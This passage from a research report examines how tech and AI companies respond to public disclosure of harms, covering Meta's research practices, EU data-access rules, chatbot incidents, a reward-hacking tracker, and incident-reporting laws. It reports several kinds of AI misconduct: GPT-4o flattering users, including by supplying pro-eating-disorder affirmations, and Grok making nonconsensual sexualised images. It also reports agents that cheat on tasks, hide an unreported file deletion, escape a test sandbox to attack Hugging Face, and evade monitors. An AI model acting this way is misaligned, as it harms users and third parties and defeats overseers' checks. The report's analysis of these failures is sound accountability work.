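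The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), said the study was a pilot designed to get round the problem that people who think Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better without it. He said Meta stopped because the pilot failed to solve this.

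These may be the same objection, since bad press could have created the expectation. The objection is reasonable because people know whether they have stopped using Facebook, so researchers can't give half of them a placebo. But it is a reason to doubt the size of the effect, and a company that wanted an answer could have tried another design. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

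LegalReader dates the start of the project to 2019, and Insurance Journal describes it as a 2020 project. Both dates are before the 2021 leak, but neither source gives an end date. If Meta had dropped the project by 2020, Haugen can't have been the reason, though a general fear of exposure could still have played a part. One employee asked whether keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies if the results leaked. This employee saw the possibility of a leak as a reason to publish, so the same risk can lead a company to share research or to drop it.

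#### The research Meta did publish

Meta also allowed some research that it could not veto. In 2020 it began a project with outside academics on its role in that year's US election, and the first four studies appeared in July 2023, after the leak. Neither Meta nor its researchers could restrict the findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). A 2025 study from the project, by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, found that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election reported a very small improvement in mood. Project Mercury had found an effect in the same direction, and Meta did not prevent the 2025 study's publication.

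But Meta agreed to the project before Haugen's leak, so the project doesn't show what it would agree to now. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project, trusted the studies but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not consider it a model for others (Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because the leak had shown how others could misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

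### Shutting out outside researchers

Companies can also limit what outsiders learn. In August 2021, a month before the Journal's series, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers had installed its browser extension, which recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and complying with its FTC order. The FTC replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research of this kind. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta had also blocked social scientists from collecting data automatically, and that an official data-sharing project begun in 2018 produced very little usable data.

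CrowdTangle is an example of disclosure leading to less access. The tool, which Facebook bought in 2016, showed which public posts were getting the most reactions. Journalists used it to report how well right-wing pages were doing, which annoyed some Facebook executives. The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and, as Meta, closed the tool in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains more data in some respects, but most news organisations can't use it.

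Twitter's case fits the argument less well. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access to the interface researchers had used to collect posts. Large-scale access soon cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, more than most academic budgets allow. Twitter charged businesses as well as critics, and it badly needed money, so revenue was probably the main motive.

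In July 2023 X, as Twitter had just become, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported an increase in hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of collecting data improperly and sought compensation for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had said. X had responded to criticism by suing the critic, whereas YouTube had given in to its advertisers in 2017. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage smaller groups from criticising a company, because they have to pay for a defence.

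### The EU's right of access

The Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from the companies. It gives researchers studying risks to people in the EU two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One lets qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit groups, ask for data that is already public, such as posts and reaction counts.

Access to internal data takes longer. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can hold the data securely and have a reason for needing it. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The researcher must publish the results free of charge. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October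 2025.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and the Commission found that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The other two breaches concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too difficult.

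This right protects research better than a company's goodwill does, because a platform can't withdraw it after bad publicity. It also partly makes up for cuts to internal research. A company that cancels a survey about body image still has to log what people see and for how long, because its advertising business depends on those logs. Outside researchers could combine the logs with their own surveys, but they can't recover answers to questions that the company never asked in earlier years.

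The United States has no comparable general law. After Sattizahn and Savage testified, Senator Coons, a member of the committee, called for Congress to pass transparency legislation (Office of Senator Coons, *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws*, 2025).

### Making ignorance expensive

Courts can weaken the incentive to avoid research by holding companies responsible for what they should have known. Failing to test a product can be negligent if reasonable care required testing. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test. In the earlier example, cancelling the study would not avoid the $50 million if a court would add it anyway because the company should have done the study.

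Social media companies already face claims of this type. In 2026 a Kentucky school district's negligence claims against Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap survived the companies' attempt to end the case before trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). But it is hard to prove what a study would have found if nobody did it, especially when the kind of harm is new. The school districts' brief relied heavily on internal documents. Juries are also likely to be harsher on a company that knew about a harm than on one that should have known, so negligence law reduces the advantage of not knowing but doesn't remove it.

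Compulsory risk assessments go further by making it an offence not to look for risks. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and pay for an independent audit, and a missing assessment was enough for the Commission to act against TikTok Lite. But the company writes the assessment, and its lawyers can review every sentence. It may be able to satisfy the rule by summarising existing research, without asking its own users uncomfortable questions.

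A court can also order the research. The August 2026 judgment, for example, requires Meta to continue its research on users. But that order covers only one company, and a general duty to do research still allows the kind of screening that Sattizahn described. Meta could run another 180 studies without asking a teenager about body image. The settlement over housing advertisements avoided a similar problem by specifying what Meta had to measure, and a research order could likewise list the questions a company must ask every year.

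## Disclosures about AI products

Chatbots are easier to study from outside than Instagram is. Meta could keep questions about body image out of its surveys, and no teenager could tell what the answers would have been. A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript that a user can post online or a parent can find on a phone, and anyone can type in the same question and see the reply. Most of the major disclosures about AI products since 2025 have therefore come from users, families, reporters and campaign groups, with little help from insiders. Companies usually responded within weeks, but outside tests found gaps in several of the changes.

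### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, when an update in April 2025 made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it praised almost any idea a user suggested, including delusional and destructive ones. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

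OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the episode. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

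OpenAI traced the flattery to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this score and other changes weakened the effect of an existing score that had limited flattery.

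Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model seemed slightly off. The company released the update anyway because it had no specific test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

Customer complaints, together with the early usage data OpenAI was watching, almost certainly caused the rollback, since no court or regulator had time to act. Customers' own ratings had also helped cause the problem. Journalists added some pressure, and several had already told Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, that they were planning stories.

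OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users seemed to like it. In August 2025, the company's technical report on GPT-5, its next main model, said sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This is close to a measured outcome, though the measurements were OpenAI's own. Many customers disliked the change because they missed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI restored the older model for paying users within days of replacing it and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Customer pressure can evidently produce quick changes in either direction, so it is unreliable protection against a harm that many customers enjoy.

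### The Raine family's lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide that spring. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* says that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork, and alleges that it later coached him towards suicide and isolated him from his family. Even before discovery began, the Raines could describe in detail what ChatGPT had told him, because they had his conversations.

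OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. This doesn't fully answer the family's accusation, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous answers.

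OpenAI published a blog post on the day of the suit promising to do better, according to *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* (Belanger, 2025). The company introduced parental controls 34 days later, on 29 September. According to CHILD USA, a child protection think tank, parents can link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 to 17, which turns on stronger filters against sexual roleplay and extreme images. If OpenAI detects an acute risk of self-harm, its moderators can send an alert.

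The family had asked for more than the September release, which provided controls only for families who set them up. Their suit called for compulsory age verification, parental consent, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In January 2026 OpenAI added software that estimates which users are under 18 and gives them stricter settings by default. This protects teenagers whose parents haven't set up the controls, but an estimate is weaker than the verification the family wanted.

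The timing is good evidence that the lawsuit led to the controls, or at least brought them forward. OpenAI had already said that parental controls were coming when other pressure followed in September. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* lists a letter about Adam's case from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, FTC orders requiring seven companies to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children, and a Senate hearing at which Matthew Raine testified. The two attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI was seeking their agreement to a corporate restructuring.

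Some of the changes may have restored protections that ChatGPT once had. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse prompts that encouraged self-harm, and the family argues that later updates softened this requirement, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

#### Do the controls work?

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler bypassed the new controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening another account. Parents receive a notice if a teenager unlinks an account, but this method leaves the link in place, so the parent isn't notified. Belanger quotes adult users who found the controls too restrictive and complained that OpenAI was treating them like children.

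The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, begins by contradicting OpenAI's web page on parental controls with the words "Not so." Eight more states sued the company on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety and say that users can easily get past some of its protections. The states also say that the sycophancy of some OpenAI models makes people dependent. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and a lawsuit filed after a safety change may concern events from before it.

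OpenAI has the data for a better test. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure measures how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. But each year OpenAI could have experts judge a random sample of those conversations and publish how often ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, with separate rates for teenagers and adults.

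### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of which other users created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after forming close relationships with its chatbots, and his family sued the company in October 2024. Character.AI introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day of the lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later added parental controls and stricter filters.

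Character.AI removed chatbots based on popular fictional characters and real people from minors' accounts. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* tested the change with accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17, and none of them could open the chatbots it tried. An adult account could open all of them, so a child could still reach them by entering a false age.

Character.AI spent about a year after the first lawsuit adding content controls, then went much further. On 29 October 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and said it would end such chats for them by 25 November. Its reasons, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), included news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

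Several groups could reasonably take credit for Character.AI's decision to ban teenagers from talking to its chatbots. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, points to the lawsuits and to regulators. The Spark, a newsletter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, links the ban to the bureau's own investigation of the site. Two senators had proposed a law against AI companions for minors the day before the company announced the ban. The lawsuits had put pressure on the company for longest, and they became a greater threat in May 2025, when a judge allowed most of the Setzer family's claims to proceed. The company didn't mention the lawsuits when it explained the ban, but it had good reason not to while it was still defending itself in court.

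The ban was a large sacrifice by the standards of these cases, because it removed the product's main feature for a whole group of users. But that group was fairly small. Under 10% of the site's roughly 20 million users said they were minors (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). Instagram would lose more by giving up personalised feeds for everyone. Even so, a lawyer for some of the families knew of nothing comparable to the ban in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

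eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the chats ended for users under 18 on 25 November. As with Instagram's limits, the ban works only if the company can tell who is a minor. Character.AI said it would estimate age partly from the characters a person chose to talk to, and its chief executive admitted that people can always get round age checks, The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports. In Australia a regulator pushed for more. eSafety sent Character.AI a legal demand for information in October 2025, and the company introduced age checks for Australian users early the next year, according to the regulator. It is not known how many children still use the chats by claiming to be adults.

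Some researchers think the ban was too broad. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), written by a team that studied young users, says the ban also ended creative and playful uses of the site. Character.AI could have kept some of these uses by restricting romantic or emotional conversations, but it had already tried narrower restrictions.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta received two warnings about its chatbots and children in 2025, and its response to the April one left much of the problem unsolved. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that some characters made with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots, would talk about sex with accounts registered to children. A few days later 404 Media published an investigation of AI Studio chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. The outlet then reported in *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform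 AI Studio* that accounts registered to minors could no longer open AI Studio on Instagram.

Meta's written rules remained permissive. They allowed a chatbot to have a romantic or sensual conversation with a child, although it could not describe sexual acts. Reuters reported the rules on 14 August from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot answers were acceptable. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had published Frances Haugen's documents four years earlier.

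Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that the passages about children were mistakes and that it had deleted them after Reuters asked about them. Meta therefore changed a written policy before the public learned of the problem. The cause is as clear as in any case in this report, because Meta itself linked the deletion to the questions. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which makes it harder to dismiss the passages as a slip.

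Meta also had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, including one that allowed demeaning statements about racial groups. It would not release the new version of the document, so outsiders could not check what else remained.

Changes to the chatbots themselves took longer. A senator opened an inquiry the day after the article, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. On 29 August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was temporarily limiting which characters they could use. In January 2026 it stopped teenagers from using the characters, though they kept access to its general AI assistant. *Meta pauses teens' access to AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp* notes that this was a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children.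 Meta had also promoted new safety features the day before Adam Mosseri's Senate hearing in 2021. In both cases the upcoming public appearance probably explains the timing better than the harm does.

### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or less. Users could request an edit of a stranger's photograph by replying to the stranger's post. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly, which humiliated the people shown but also let researchers count the pictures.

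AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued unsuccessfully in 2023, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

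X restricted Grok's image generation in two stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, which the British government criticised as turning unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general also announced an investigation, and X said it would stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

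Regulators were probably the main cause of the broader restriction. X had known about the images for about two weeks and had responded by charging for the feature. It tightened the rules only when several governments were acting at once. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service in Britain. The AI Forensics figures helped by showing that the problem went beyond a few shocking examples. The 3 million estimate came out on 22 January, too late to have influenced either restriction.

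Reuters tested whether the restrictions worked. Nine of its reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the large numbers seen at the start of the month, but people could still make them privately and post them elsewhere.

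### Were AI companies really quicker?

The table gives the time from the first widespread public disclosure to the first major product change. Meta deleted its rules from an internal document sooner, but that was only a written policy change.

| Case | Product change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Previous version restored | 4 days |
| Grok's images | Limits on editing pictures of real people | About 2 weeks |
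| Meta's chatbot rules | Chatbots retrained for teenagers | 15 days to the announcement |
| The Raine lawsuit | Parental controls | 34 days |
| The Setzer lawsuit | No open-ended chat for minors | 13 months |

These responses to AI disclosures were fast compared with the almost five years between the Instagram research and Meta's settlement with the states, or the six years Facebook took to correct who saw its housing advertisements. But some other responses were also fast. Apple suspended Siri grading within a week, and Pornhub removed most of its videos in ten days. ChatGPT was only three years old at the end of 2025, so no response to a disclosure about it could yet have taken six years. Some of the disclosures that seem to have achieved nothing may still lead to changes.

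Central control may help explain the speed, but it doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and could replace GPT-4o for every user in a day. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that a company can't do this once people have downloaded its model. But Meta and YouTube also run their feeds centrally and can change them overnight, and Character.AI had the same control over its chatbots and took 13 months. A rollback also requires an acceptable earlier version. OpenAI had one in April 2025, because a single update had caused the problem, but had none after the Raine lawsuit, which challenged how ChatGPT had behaved over many months.

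Identifiable victims do not explain how quickly companies changed either. The quickest change followed general complaints about flattery, and Meta deleted its rules without anyone naming a child they had harmed. The slowest change followed the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Identifiable victims matter more for how long the pressure lasts. Setzer's mother could sue Character.AI and keep the case going for a year, whereas users annoyed by flattery had little to sue over once OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

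The order of the table more closely matches how much the company had to give up for each change. OpenAI lost almost nothing by restoring a model that people had been using happily a week earlier. Meta could retrain its chatbots for teenagers without changing the feeds it makes its money from, and X kept most of Grok's image tools. Character.AI had to withdraw its main product from up to a tenth of its users, and it tried several less drastic measures first. The parental controls are a partial exception, since OpenAI gave up little by adding them but took longer than it did with the rollback, probably because engineers had to build them.

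### Gray Swan's tracker

In the cases above, the public learned of the harm before anyone had measured it consistently across companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, instead starts with measurement and publishes safety test results for named AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole instead of doing a task properly.

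Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The published score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

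| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Like Gender Shades, the tracker names rival companies. Naming them has some chance of working because a business that delegates work to an agent suffers directly when the agent cheats. The spread of scores also shows that developers have a way to improve.

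Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked first. These facts are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though they are not evidence that the scores are wrong.

#### What a follow-up would have to measure

The tracker is too new to have changed anything, and a lower score for the next Grok or Gemini would not by itself show that it had, because scores were already improving before it launched. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5. A follow-up would need to show that improvement sped up after December 2026. Gray Swan could help by testing old and new models on the same private scenarios, and by keeping the results of a few other benchmarks secret for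 a year. If models improved much more on the published benchmarks than on comparable secret ones, publication would be a likely cause.

Small changes will mean little. The likely range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so a fall from 4.1% to 2% could easily be chance. Models with extreme scores also tend to move towards the average on a second test, even if they haven't changed.

Cheating is also hard to detect. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. A model that had learned to hide its cheating could therefore score as well as one that had stopped. A follow-up would need people to check a sample of the runs its detector had cleared and report how many involved cheating.

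Even a genuine fall in the score would show only that agents cheat less in Gray Swan's tests. To measure whether they cheat less in real work, companies that use these agents would have to check random samples of finished work before and after a new model arrives. The gap between tests and real work has already mattered once, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

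## Incident reporting: evidence from software flaws and automated cars, and the new AI rules

California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious safety incidents since January 2026. Yet the state office that receives the reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The AI rules are too new to show how such reports affect products, so the best evidence comes from two older systems. For decades, security researchers have reported software flaws to the companies responsible, and since 2021 carmakers have had to report crashes involving automated driving to the US government.

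### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publication. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which lets attackers learn how to exploit the flaw, and telling only the vendor, who may leave it unfixed. Gender Shades borrowed its advance notice from this practice.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own, has one of the best-known versions. Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the rules in a list of frequently asked questions, which it has updated since:

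1. The team privately sends the vendor a detailed technical description of the flaw, which starts a 90-day clock.
2. The vendor checks the report, writes a fix and releases it to users.
3. If the fix comes out within the 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it.
4. If no fix comes out, Project Zero publishes the details at the deadline anyway.

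A vendor that has nearly finished a fix can ask for up to 14 more days. No law enforces the deadline, but vendors take it seriously because attackers will read the published details and customers will blame the vendor for leaving them exposed.

Around the start of 2020, vendors were meeting Project Zero's 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. Project Zero later calculated that the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. These figures don't show how much the deadline sped up fixes, because every vendor gets the same deadline and there is no comparison group. Project Zero's unusually detailed reports probably also make flaws easier to fix.

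In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after the public learned of a flaw. They used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that it matters who sends the report and how well they explain it.

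However, The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the same team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed ones went unpatched for longer. The two results can both be right if researchers mostly kept the worst flaws private and vendors fixed the worst flaws first, because private reports would then look more effective than they were. Arora and colleagues found that vendors did patch severe flaws faster. So the 29-day estimate depends on adjusting properly for severity, and it describes the industry as it was more than 20 years ago, before most software updated itself. I would be surprised if publicity made no difference, but 29 days is not a reliable figure for today.

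Publicity can make vendors patch faster, and *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that pressure from legislation did too.

#### Publishing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of publishing a little information much sooner. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026), updated on 3 November, lists several flaws the team had reported to Apple four days earlier, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

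Willis (2025) justified the trial in its announcement by explaining that even if a chip maker fixes a flaw promptly, phone owners remain exposed until the phone's manufacturer adds the fix to an update. The manufacturer can learn from an early public notice that a fix is coming.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure the change put on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. Google also competes with many of the companies it names.

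### Crash reports from automated cars

On 29 June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake while the driver keeps watch.

Under the current version, which NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes, a company has five days to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

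- someone died or went to hospital
- a car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag went off.

For self-driving cars, a crash also counts if a vehicle needed towing, and companies report many smaller crashes monthly, including those that probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage.

A company has to report even if it thinks its software was not at fault. This was a large change from NHTSA's older early-warning rules, under which manufacturers reported deaths only if somebody had alleged a defect, and only every three months. Those reports didn't identify cars with automated systems.

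NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to examine. It can send a special investigation team to a single crash, demand more information from the company, or open a formal defect investigation. If it finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, although companies usually recall the vehicles before it does. In October 2024, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after receiving reports of four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

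The path from reports to a recall is clearer for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. Waymo had reported some of them under the order, and officials had found others in public videos. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over such collisions. It had already updated the cars' software during the investigation, so the recall mostly put that fix on record. The reports contributed, but it's hard to say how much, since Waymo could see the same crashes in its own data.

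#### How fast do reports need to be?

The original order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, which meant keeping staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days because its follow-up often did not begin for several days, and companies usually contacted it directly about the most notable crashes anyway. It kept the limit at five days because evidence could disappear if it waited longer.

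The agency also stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly notices that nothing had happened. It now expects the order to take companies 19,208 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the reports must remain mandatory, and what happened at Cruise in 2023 supports that.

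#### Cruise

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permits. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. They also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports under the federal order.

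On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash. The financial penalties came about a year later and were small by comparison, with $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

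The link between disclosure and change is about as strong here as in any case in this report. The DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road in a day, and did so 22 days after the crash. It cited two reasons, so it might have suspended Cruise's permits over the crash even if the company had been candid. Cruise could not hide the dragging for long, because there was a victim, a video and a second agency with its own information.

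### What the AI rules require

Three American states and the EU now require reports about advanced AI models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier" developers, meaning those that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

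| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
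| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public gets | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report from the office | Audit results and yearly state reports | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
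| Can the recipient order a model withdrawn? | No | No | No | Yes, through the European Commission |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California shortens its deadline to 24 hours and requires the developer to tell the police or another public safety agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (McGuireWoods, 2025). New York signed its act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, but kept its own shorter deadline, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York also requires developers to register with the state. SB 53 and SB 315 also protect whistleblowers, which gives the states another way to learn about incidents.

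Illinois made the largest addition by requiring large developers to have an independent safety audit of their frontier models every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first to mandate such audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the bill sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing their results. An auditor with good access might find an incident that the developer had missed or decided not to report.

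#### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It must be one of the following:

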